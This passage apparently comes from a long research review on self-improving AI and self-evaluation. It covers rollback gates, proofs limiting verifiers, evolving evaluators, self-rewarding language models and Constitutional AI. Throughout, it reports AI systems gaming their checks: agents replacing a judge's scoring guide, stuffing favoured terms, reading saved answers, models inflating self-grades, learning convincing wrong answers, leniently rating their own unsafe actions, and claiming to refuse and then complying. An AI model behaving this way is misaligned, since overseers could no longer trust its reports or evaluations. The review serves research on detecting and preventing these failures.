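The self-test gate achieved about four-fifths of the improvement without any outside evidence. The audit did better than the gate for three models, by 0.9 to 3.2 points, and worse by 0.2 for the fourth. Adding each rule's average drop to its average final score gives average best scores of 14.6, 14.4 and 15.8, so the models found similarly good programs under all three rules, but the unprotected models later lost theirs.

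Rollback might help even if the tests are uninformative. When most late updates damage a good program, a rule that rejects many updates will preserve it, whatever the rule's reasons. None of the rules in the experiment rejects updates at random, so we can't easily tell how much the self-written tests contributed. Guo and colleagues conclude that an agent that writes its own checks also needs some external acceptance test. The pilot supports a weaker conclusion, that an audit adds some benefit to rollback. The experiments on other games don't show whether an external test is necessary, because they compare the audit only with no protection.

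Rollback has limits outside a game. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) tested it on agents that handle simulated airline customers. Restoring a stored copy of an agent's old instructions brought back its old behaviour, within normal random variation. Without a stored copy, the system had to write a new edit to undo the change, and the share of tasks that returned to their original outcome was 16 percentage points lower than normal random variation would explain.

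Even a perfect rollback cannot undo what happened while the changes were live. In that time, they altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, for better or worse. A real system might have issued a customer a refund, which restoring the old instructions would not reverse. Wang and Qi argue that easy rollback cannot make up for a weak check, because the system would only keep swapping one version for another.

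### A limit on inside evidence

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any rule can judge updates from the evidence that the agent can see. Let α be the probability of rejecting an update that does no harm, and β the probability of accepting one that makes the program worse. For brevity, call these good and bad updates. Let D be the distinguishability of the two, which mathematicians call total variation distance. To find D, take any event in the evidence, such as "every test passes", and compare its probability after a good update with its probability after a bad one. D is the largest such difference for any event. Then

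α + β ≥ 1 − D.

The rule accepts a good update with probability 1 − α and a bad one with probability β. Because the rule uses only this evidence, these two probabilities can differ by at most D. So (1 − α) − β ≤ D, which rearranges to α + β ≥ 1 − D.

If D = 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Suppose good updates pass all the tests 95% of the time and bad ones pass 75% of the time. Accepting every update that passes gives α = 0.05 and β = 0.75. If the model then makes the tests harder, so that 60% of good updates and 40% of bad ones pass, fewer bad updates are accepted but more good ones are rejected. Both error rates become 0.4, and their total is still 0.8.

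The limit is mild when D is large, so it does not show that self-written tests are useless. The same limit applies to an external audit, with D calculated from the audit's evidence. Outside evidence helps only if it separates good updates from bad ones better than the evidence the agent already has.

False rejections slow an agent down, while false acceptances can damage it. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for writing tests automatically, found that its tests for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents, erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official tests more often accepted wrong ones. The automatic tests might therefore be safer in a self-improvement loop, but the researchers have not yet tried them in one.

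*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the worst case, not on average error rates. For any automatic gate that always reaches a decision, there is a candidate program that runs the gate on its own code, then works badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either decision is wrong. No such gate can therefore accept every real improvement and reject every other program. A gate that uses random choices and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible. Asking for just one improvement from a list of candidates does not help either, because the list can contain a similar trap.

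A gate can avoid the problem by setting a time limit and running each of a finite number of candidates. Its guarantee then covers only the score within that limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raise the time-limited score every time while lowering the true one. For example, if a gate scores only the first hour of a program's work, later versions might do better during that hour and worse afterwards. These proofs rule out a perfect general gate, but they don't establish how often a gate will fail on the updates real agents propose.

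### Failures in working systems

A check can stop distinguishing good from bad without anyone noticing. Wang and Qi found an example on their own platform, where a judge scored the variety of training data from 0 to 1. Its instructions were to give lower scores to data drawn mostly from a few sources. The version in use on the platform returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whatever the balance of sources. It gave the same score when they deleted every mention of balance from its instructions.

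The judge ignored balance completely in 9 of the 37 configurations tested for this, and it never reported an error. A more exact instruction solved the problem by capping the score at 0.10 if one source supplied more than half the data. The judge followed this instruction in all 30 test runs, but it never gave such a low score under the original wording.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures in systems that automatically rewrite the instructions of other language models. One system was supposed to bring a judge's ratings of code, on a five-point scale, closer to reference ratings. It replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings in the required format, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because these 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the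 judge's real ratings had been. The system selected the placeholder as the best version of the guide, and only a human review caught the mistake. The edit bypassed the check by changing its input, as the removal of markers did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Another system gamed its check by telling an agent to fill its explanations with terms that a judge favoured. The pass rate for those explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

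In Wahi's later design, one language model proposes a change and another reviews it, but neither can apply it. Fixed rules can overrule the reviewer's approval. After a change is applied, the system reruns the evaluation and restores the old instructions if the pass rate has fallen. In about fifty rounds, these safeguards rejected or reversed changes 13 times. Six of those were rollbacks of changes the reviewer had approved, one of which had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

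The design also includes "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass. The idea came by accident, when agents scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract reviews even though one expected answer was an error that no sensible analysis would produce. The agents had found saved answers in their files, and without access to those files the score was 68.1%. Wahi's evidence comes from one family of models and mostly from sets of fewer than 20 cases. The systems are private, so other researchers cannot rerun them.

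A grader that agents cannot edit may still have flaws they can exploit. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that cannot edit its scoring software, an arrangement similar to Eurisko's protected layer. Ganesan's agents still exploited lenient scoring rules four times. In a contest to build the smallest model that could add numbers, one agent reduced its counted parameters to one by rewriting four others as constants in the code. In two of the four cases, the agents mentioned the exploit in their reports before Ganesan found it in the scores.

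Ganesan also let an agent write the scoring program for a task, which was to find a short sequence of comparisons that sorts any 31 inputs. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent accidentally reversed the scale, so a sequence of 186 earned 1.0, the record earned 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have earned 0.364. The system's automatic validation missed the mistake, and so did a second agent that tried 23 ways of fooling the scorer, because both checked only whether the scorer accepted the right sequences. No agent found a sequence of 179, so the mistake didn't affect the result.

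Ganesan's system has a separate gate for changes to its own instructions and tools. The gate rejected the only update it received, a set of working tips the system had written for itself. The tips raised the average score on one group of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, and the gate allowed cost to rise by at most 50%. All of the system's discoveries therefore came from its original instructions and tools.

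Faults in a fixed grader can also spread to later versions of an agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of the benchmark tasks used untrusted security certificates, so the system added an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

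### Evaluators that change on purpose

An agent can also outgrow a fixed grader. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a system that improved an agent that writes scientific papers while the automated reviewer stayed the same. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the papers used to measure progress, so its decisions no longer showed which changes to the writer were improvements. Yet those decisions matched human ones on only about 78% of a separate set of papers.

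Their alternative takes the step that the Hyperagents researchers left for the future, and lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The search has periods called epochs, and works as follows:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system edits other evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject papers.
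3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if it beats the old one on a cautious estimate of accuracy on the anchor. The old evaluator wins ties.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and grades agents again when the search returns to them.

Pu and colleagues point out that when the grading criteria change, a higher score may reflect the new criteria instead of better work. The last step addresses this problem. In a run without deletion, the ranking of agents barely changed after the system replaced an evaluator, and the system eventually stopped replacing evaluators.

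The agents in this system edit their own check, but an edit takes effect only if it passes an external check. Iacob and colleagues prove that if each evaluator's estimated accuracy on the anchor is within η of its true accuracy there, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the old evaluator. With η = 0.03, one replacement can lower accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't cover work unlike the examples in the anchor.

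A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers written by the new system's agent, compared with 21.8% for the agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. The two searches had similar costs. One of the reviewers came from the new system, but the other three also accepted more of its agent's papers. No human experts judged the papers.

Iacob and colleagues also used the changing evaluators to correct a bias toward machine-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. After replacing a reviewer, the new system collected the machine-written papers that reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, but it agreed with human decisions only 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the fixed-evaluator search's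 best reviewer. The method also penalises a reviewer for accepting any paper in the collection, even a good one.

The evidence from programming is weaker. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, the best agent from the new system passed the final tests on 23 of 28 tasks (82.1%), only two more than the best agent from the fixed-evaluator search (75.0%). The new system graded programs with an evolving code reviewer as well as ordinary tests. Before it found its best agent, it used three replacement reviewers, but each accepted at least 93% of failing programs, so they can't have given the search much guidance. The final reviewer accepted only 21% of failing programs, but also only 35% of working ones.

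The University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), calls it preliminary and says longer searches are needed to see how far it can scale. The research group's explanation, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), recommends that evaluation improve automatically to keep up with any self-improving system. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, start from the same problem: self-improving agents usually assume a reliable measure already exists. They let the measures evolve along with the agents' skills, and Iacob and colleagues report that this approach also depends on known answers to keep the measures reliable.

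People still have to supply those answers. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor ties them to the judgements it contains. To improve on those judgements, designers must add another objective, such as the reward for rejecting machine-written papers, and decide whether that objective is a good one.

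## Language models rewarded by their own grades

A model that writes its own tests still has to produce a program that passes them. Some training methods use a weaker check, rewarding the model according to the grade it gives its own answer. The model may have no file to edit, but the grader is part of the network that training adjusts. Training can therefore raise the grade by improving the answers, making bad answers look better, or making the grader more generous.

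### When the grade is the reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting study the simplest case, in which a model writes an answer, grades it between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. They prove that such an agent does best by inflating its grades if the top grade is always available and honest work earns less on average.

Suppose honest work earns at most 0.7 per step and the agent discounts future rewards by γ. Then

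value of always giving the top grade = 1/(1 − γ)

value of one honest step and then the best possible future ≤ 0.7 + γ/(1 − γ).

The first value is larger by at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.9, the values are 10 and at most 9.7. The agent faces the same comparison at every step, so honesty never increases its return. The quality of the answer doesn't affect the reward, so the agent has no reason to write either a good answer or a bad one. The lemma establishes an incentive, but a real training run might not produce an agent that acts on it.

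Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They used an external score to measure the real quality of each answer. For summaries this was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, so an "accuracy" of 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was right. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. Inflation is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy.

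| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward | Inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score | – |
| Honest | yes | external score | about 0.55 |
| Self-grade | yes | the model's own grade | about 0.92 |

When Llama's own grade was the reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The training method may explain the low accuracy. After each round, it compares the reward with a running average, and if the reward is higher, it makes both the answer and the grade more likely. For example, if the average is 0.6 and the model gives a poor summary 0.9, training reinforces both the poor summary and the high grade.

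In the self-grade condition, grades could be expected to rise, since training rewarded the grade and the model could write any number. The honest condition uses the same grading prompt but ignores the grade, so it shows how much inflation occurs without that reward. On summaries, this was 0.55, or about 60% of the total. The honest condition didn't reward accurate grades either, so training gave the model no incentive to correct its overconfidence.

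The other 0.37 comes from connecting the grade to the reward, but only part of it is due to higher grades. If accuracy in the honest condition was about 0.20, as in the control, the average grade there was about 0.75, compared with about 0.97 in the self-grade condition. Grades in the self-grade condition would then have been 0.22 higher and accuracy 0.15 lower.

Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarising make inflation more attractive. A simpler possible explanation is that inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, because a grade can't exceed 1. A model that gave itself a 1 on every film review and got 80% of them right would have an inflation of 0.20.

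Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, yet still got about 75% of the sums right. Probably the model could already do single-digit arithmetic and training gave it no reason to stop answering correctly. The paper suggests instead that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but a right answer by itself earned no reward in this condition.

### Convincing a judge

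In most self-rewarding systems, the model judges its answers in a separate step, so a high score depends on how it judges the answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 write four answers to each prompt and score them out of five. They then trained the model to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest, and the updated model judged the next batch. Earlier systems that learned from a model's critiques, such as those based on written principles, usually trained a separate judge and then froze it.

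In this case, the judge improved as it changed. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over three versions of the model, and the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The answers also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues stopped after the third version and left open whether reward hacking could occur in their system.

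Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that it can in a similar one. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The same model then read each question, answer and explanation, and accepted or rejected the answer. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

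After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The gap between them was 0.74. The judge can't accept more than all of the answers, so the gap can't exceed 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, and the result lies just below that limit. The exact relation is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected).

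In one of three runs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65.1% before training to 90.6% after it, while the share of right answers it rejected barely changed, ending at 3.5%. The final gap was therefore 0.8 × 0.906 − 0.2 × 0.035, or about 0.72.

A model that is usually right has few wrong answers to grade as right, so the gap can be large only when the model is often wrong. For the headline figure, Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with its longer reasoning turned off. In a test with reasoning turned on, accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09. Low accuracy also occurs without these restrictions. On recent programming problems, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B reasoned freely and wrote correct programs about 30% of the time, but accepted about 58% of its programs before any self-play training.

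Because the writer and the judge were the same model, training could have made the answers more convincing or the judge more lenient. Zhou tested this by freezing the original judge and showing it answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. Only the answers had changed, so the model had at least partly learned to game the judge. The later wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly set out, but they contained incorrect arithmetic.

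### Why other judges were fooled

A judge with no answer key can solve the problem again or decide whether the answer looks right, so an answer can earn the reward just by looking right. At the start of Zhou's experiment, about 72% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong, as were nearly all the answers it rejected. Most training pairs therefore probably ranked one wrong answer above another and taught the model which mistakes were more convincing. When Zhou chose the pairs by correctness instead, the gap stayed flat and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

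Other models, which had no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. These figures come from the run with the smallest effect on the panel:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original self-judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
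| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The increase was much smaller for Llama than for the self-judge, so some of what the model learned may have been specific to its own judge. But Llama also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. By the end it accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often, down from 27.

A panel helps if its members make different mistakes. If the three judges had decided independently, all three would have accepted about 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or 47%, of the wrong answers instead of 55%. Zhou explains the excess by supposing that every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer. An answer plausible enough for each judge to accept will then pass even if the panel requires a unanimous vote. Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change.

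Selection can have the same effect without any training. In a programming experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou kept the one its judge rated highest. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the real pass rate grew from 20 percentage points for a single program to 59 for the top-rated of 16, while the real pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none.

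### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer when unsure helped little, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and accepted an answer only if the two matched. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%. Hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well, and this version accepted 97% of right answers.

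A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false acceptance rate should be at most 7%. Zhou concludes that the far higher rate under the earlier instructions came from anchoring, meaning that seeing the answer influenced the judge's own solution. That is plausible, but the fix also changed the rule for accepting an answer. Instead of giving a score, the judge now had to reach exactly the same answer itself, which would prevent some errors even if it could still be influenced.

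The repair also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The repair stopped the false progress, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

Having the judge answer first also has drawbacks. The judge must attempt every problem itself, and it must be good at solving them. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that software can compare, which essays don't provide. It relies on the judge and the writer making different mistakes. In the maths experiment, the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the restricted writer solved about 20%. A judge without that advantage would probably share more of the writer's errors.

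### Rewarding a "yes"

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked a model "Is the answer correct?" after each solution and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base judged its own solutions, using its current weights as it trained. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when training used the correct answers. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about equally well.

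This looks very different from Zhou's result on the same problems. One likely reason is that this model could write out full solutions and had room to improve, whereas Zhou's answer format restricted the model's reasoning. The two results are closer than they seem, because the improvement did not last. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well after accuracy levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply.

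The solutions had become formulaic. In some, the model repeated the final answer many times or called it the only logical conclusion. In one problem, Danny orders food worth $15 and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the correct answer is $3. The trained model gave its answer, 12, before doing any calculation. It then gave the total as $18 and wrote "18 - 18 + 12 = 12".

Adding three frozen models from other families as judges and averaging the rewards from all four made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the correct answers to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1% accuracy declined only slightly.

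Rentschler and Roberts suggest that so few answers were enough because they anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also matter. Suppose a convincing wrong answer normally gets a "yes" probability of 0.99 and a clumsier one gets 0.90, a difference in reward of about 0.1. If the judge has the correct answer, it might give the wrong one a probability of 0.001, which lowers the reward by about 6.9 compared with a right answer. A penalty of 6.9 on 1% of prompts averages 0.069 per prompt, nearly as much as the gain from persuasion on the others. The writer isn't told which problems have a known answer, so it can't work honestly on only those.

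This works like an occasional audit. It is easy to do where people have some correct answers, but the experiment used only school maths problems, for which all the answers exist. For a task with no known answers, there would be nothing to put in the judge's prompt.

### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also reward itself without reading its answers. In one method, it attempts a problem several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that gives it. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15, training rewards the five, and 12 will probably be even more common the next time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that this training strengthens the model's existing preference until the majority answer's share approaches 100%, whether that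 answer is right or wrong.

At first this can help, because a model's most common answer is often right. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 maths problems, training on majority-vote answers initially worked as well as training on correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

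Rewards based on the model's confidence failed too, in ways that depended on the formula. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Each extra word makes the product smaller, so the model learned to write very short answers. Other rewards favored low average uncertainty per word, and the model padded its answers with repetition because repeated text is easy to predict.

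Wrong majority answers seem to be an important cause of the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ordinary majority voting with a version that left out the problems on which the majority was wrong. The ordinary version collapsed, while the filtered one stayed stable. Because the filter requires correct answers, it is more useful for identifying a cause of the collapse than for preventing it.

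Wrong answers alone do not always cause a collapse. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers to those problems but still improved on other tests. More generally, training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. They suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally.

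*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes that the collapse results from how problems affect one another. Training on one problem also shifts the model's answers to others, and with many problems these shifts can reinforce a change in a shared direction. Removing this direction from the model's output eliminated the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with the size of the training set. The explanation would also account for why a model can be wrong about a few problems without losing its ability to solve the rest.

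Self-judging works better when checking is much easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking an answer takes only arithmetic. He and colleagues trained a model on its own verdicts on these puzzles. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the model had learned to exploit the judge, but then recovered, and real performance kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt, while a version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

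Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, also report real gains on Countdown and on integration problems, whose answers a judge can check by differentiating them. A system that also wrote its own practice problems improved by 8% over its starting model. In such tasks the judge can check an answer without relying on how convincing it looks. School maths problems have no such shortcut, because checking a solution takes almost as much work as finding it.

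### Leniency without a reward

Models can grade themselves generously even when they aren't trained on the grades. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten existing models that gained nothing by being lenient. Each model rated the correctness or risk of the same action in different settings. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as the user's input. In the other settings, the model rated the action either in the same reply that produced it or in answer to a follow-up question.

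The models tended to be more favourable in the last two settings. One experiment used software patches, because running ordinary tests could show whether a patch worked. When the model rated patches in a new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch after a follow-up question, and to 89% when it rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so the bias was greatest for the patches where a check was most useful.

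Some ratings changed drastically. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. In another experiment, comments hidden in a program led models to write insecure code, and in one setting the models were five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as their own work. Letting a model reason at greater length did not reliably reduce these differences.

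Telling the model that it had written a patch made little difference to its rating, usually less than half a point out of ten. The bias depended mainly on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually just written the patch. For the software patches, the bias largely disappeared when the same judge rated another model's work, even in the follow-up format. A developer who tests a judge only on stored examples could therefore miss the bias.

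This bias may explain some of the inflation in Africa and Ting's honest condition, where the model graded each answer immediately after writing it. They did not repeat the grading in a new conversation, so how much the bias contributed is unknown.

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and its history into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This is easy but takes more computing, because the model has to process the history again. Their tests were fairly short, and they don't know how strong the bias is in long, realistic tasks. A new conversation would not solve the problem of persuasive wrong answers, either. Zhou's judge already received each answer in a separate prompt, and the writer still learned to fool it during training.

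## Models checked against their own stated principles

The self-grading models were given little more than a question such as whether an answer was correct. Developers can instead write down a principle and train a model on its own judgement of whether its answers follow that principle. A written principle is easier to inspect than a network's learned standard for a good answer, because people can read it. But a principle can be so vague that almost any answer satisfies it, and in some training methods the model writes the principle itself.

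### Constitutional AI

The best-known method of this kind comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had language models apply them. They still relied on people to judge helpfulness.

They began with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The first stage of training works as follows:

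1. The researchers draw a principle at random and ask the same model to criticise its answer by that principle. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
2. The model rewrites its answer in response to the criticism and now advises against the hacking.
3. It repeats these steps with newly drawn principles, producing four revisions for each request.
4. A second model, which has had only general pretraining on text, learns to imitate the revisions, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

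The second stage uses reinforcement learning:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request.
2. A separate feedback model reads both answers and a randomly drawn principle, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
3. A preference model learns to score answers from about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.
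4. Reinforcement learning trains the first-stage model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

| Step | What does the judging | Does the judge change? | What the trained model can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | the original helpful model, on its own answers | no | nothing, because it learns from finished revisions |
| Comparing answers | the feedback model | no | the answers it supplies for comparison |
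| Reinforcement learning | the preference model | no | its own answers, and so its score |

The model that receives the reward never grades itself, although Bai and colleagues describe the method as self-improvement. It can game the preference model, but it cannot edit that model or the constitution. They suggest updating the preference model during training in future work.

Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revised answers were generally less harmful. In an example about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision already included advice against theft. The fourth critique was that a frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggested a child was involved, and the next revision dropped the point about the law. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique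 worked almost as well, so a sensible-looking critique is weak evidence about why an answer improved.

### Overtraining and small models

When reinforcement learning went on too long, the assistant began to game the preference model. Some replies were too harsh, and many included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". It gave this reassurance even to someone who asked whether white people were superior to other races. Presumably the preference model scored such phrases highly whether or not they suited the question.

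Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated answers, and they found that drawing from all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using one. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability near 1, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. A preference of 0.99, for example, became 0.6. The preference model could still learn which answer was better, but training pushed it less toward giving extreme answers extreme scores. They judged most of these improvements by reading samples.

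Their main model had 52 billion parameters. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the method with Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, and its helpfulness score fell by 9.8%. But the model also began to end some answers by wishing the user a great day over and over.

Zhang traced this to the first stage, in which many of the model's own revisions contained repeated emojis. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, chose between the answers in the second stage, but it did not prevent the collapse because it was told to pick the less harmful answer, and a repeated farewell is harmless. Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models. The evidence for this is thin, since the fault came from bad training examples that, as Zhang also suggests, a developer could have removed.

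The critique step can fail in small models before any training takes place. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after suppressing their tendency to refuse requests. The two models based on Llama greatly reduced the harm in their answers. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Yet these models did fairly well on multiple-choice safety questions, so recognising harm there did not ensure that they would find it in their own answers.

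### When one vague principle is enough

A vague principle can still be a useful check. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) replaced the constitution with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The resulting preference model, at 175 billion parameters, detected harmful answers better than one trained on human feedback. An assistant trained with this preference model and human judgements of helpfulness was almost as harmless as one trained with the longer constitution. Smaller models did not learn enough from the single principle.

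The question format probably helped, because the feedback model had to choose between two answers and could not approve both, however vague the principle was. The feedback model was also separate from the assistant, so training the assistant could not change how the feedback model applied the principle.

Kundu and colleagues warn that their approach leaves the AI to decide what is good for humanity. The AI's interpretation depends on its pretraining data and may vary with language and culture. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that any resulting bias may be hard to discover before people use the system. Kundu and colleagues had finer control over particular harms when they used more specific principles.

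Different judges can also read the same principle differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that "minimize harm" might cover only physical injury, or also distress and damage to reputation. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When it heard that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. It later released them because continued confinement might do more harm than good.

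He, Nadeem and colleagues borrow two remedies for vague rules from the law: rewriting the rules and telling judges how to interpret them. Both made a panel of AI judges agree more often on 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations with chatbots.

### Training a model to agree with its own rules

In Constitutional AI, people write the principles. A model can also state its own rules, but it may not follow them. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models how they handled 45 categories of harmful request and then tested their behaviour. Consistency scores, out of 1, were 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B. In most of the failures, a model claimed it would always refuse and then complied.

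o4-mini had the best score, 0.80, but Mittal left out 13 of the 45 categories, where the model either declined to describe its rule or gave one too vague to test. Counting these as failures would lower its score to 0.57, only just above GPT-4.1's.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, developed a training method that rewards a model when its behaviour agrees with its stated rule. The model answers a general question about how it handles some type of request, and separately responds to a particular request of that type. It does not see the rule when it writes the response, or the response when it writes the rule. A scoring function φ then measures how well they agree, and training tries to raise

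average of φ(rule, response).

The score can rise through a change in either the rule or the response. A weight λ between 0 and 1 determines how much training adjusts each:

training loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss.

Both losses fall as φ rises, but the behaviour loss adjusts only the responses and the explanation loss adjusts only the rules. The model learns to write responses that fit its rules when λ = 1, which Pres and colleagues call behaviour training, and rules that fit its responses when λ = 0, which they call explanation training. They also tried a mixture with λ = 0.5. In each behaviour update, the model writes eight responses, and training reinforces those that agree with one of its rules more than the group's average. Rule updates work the same way, with eight rules and one response.

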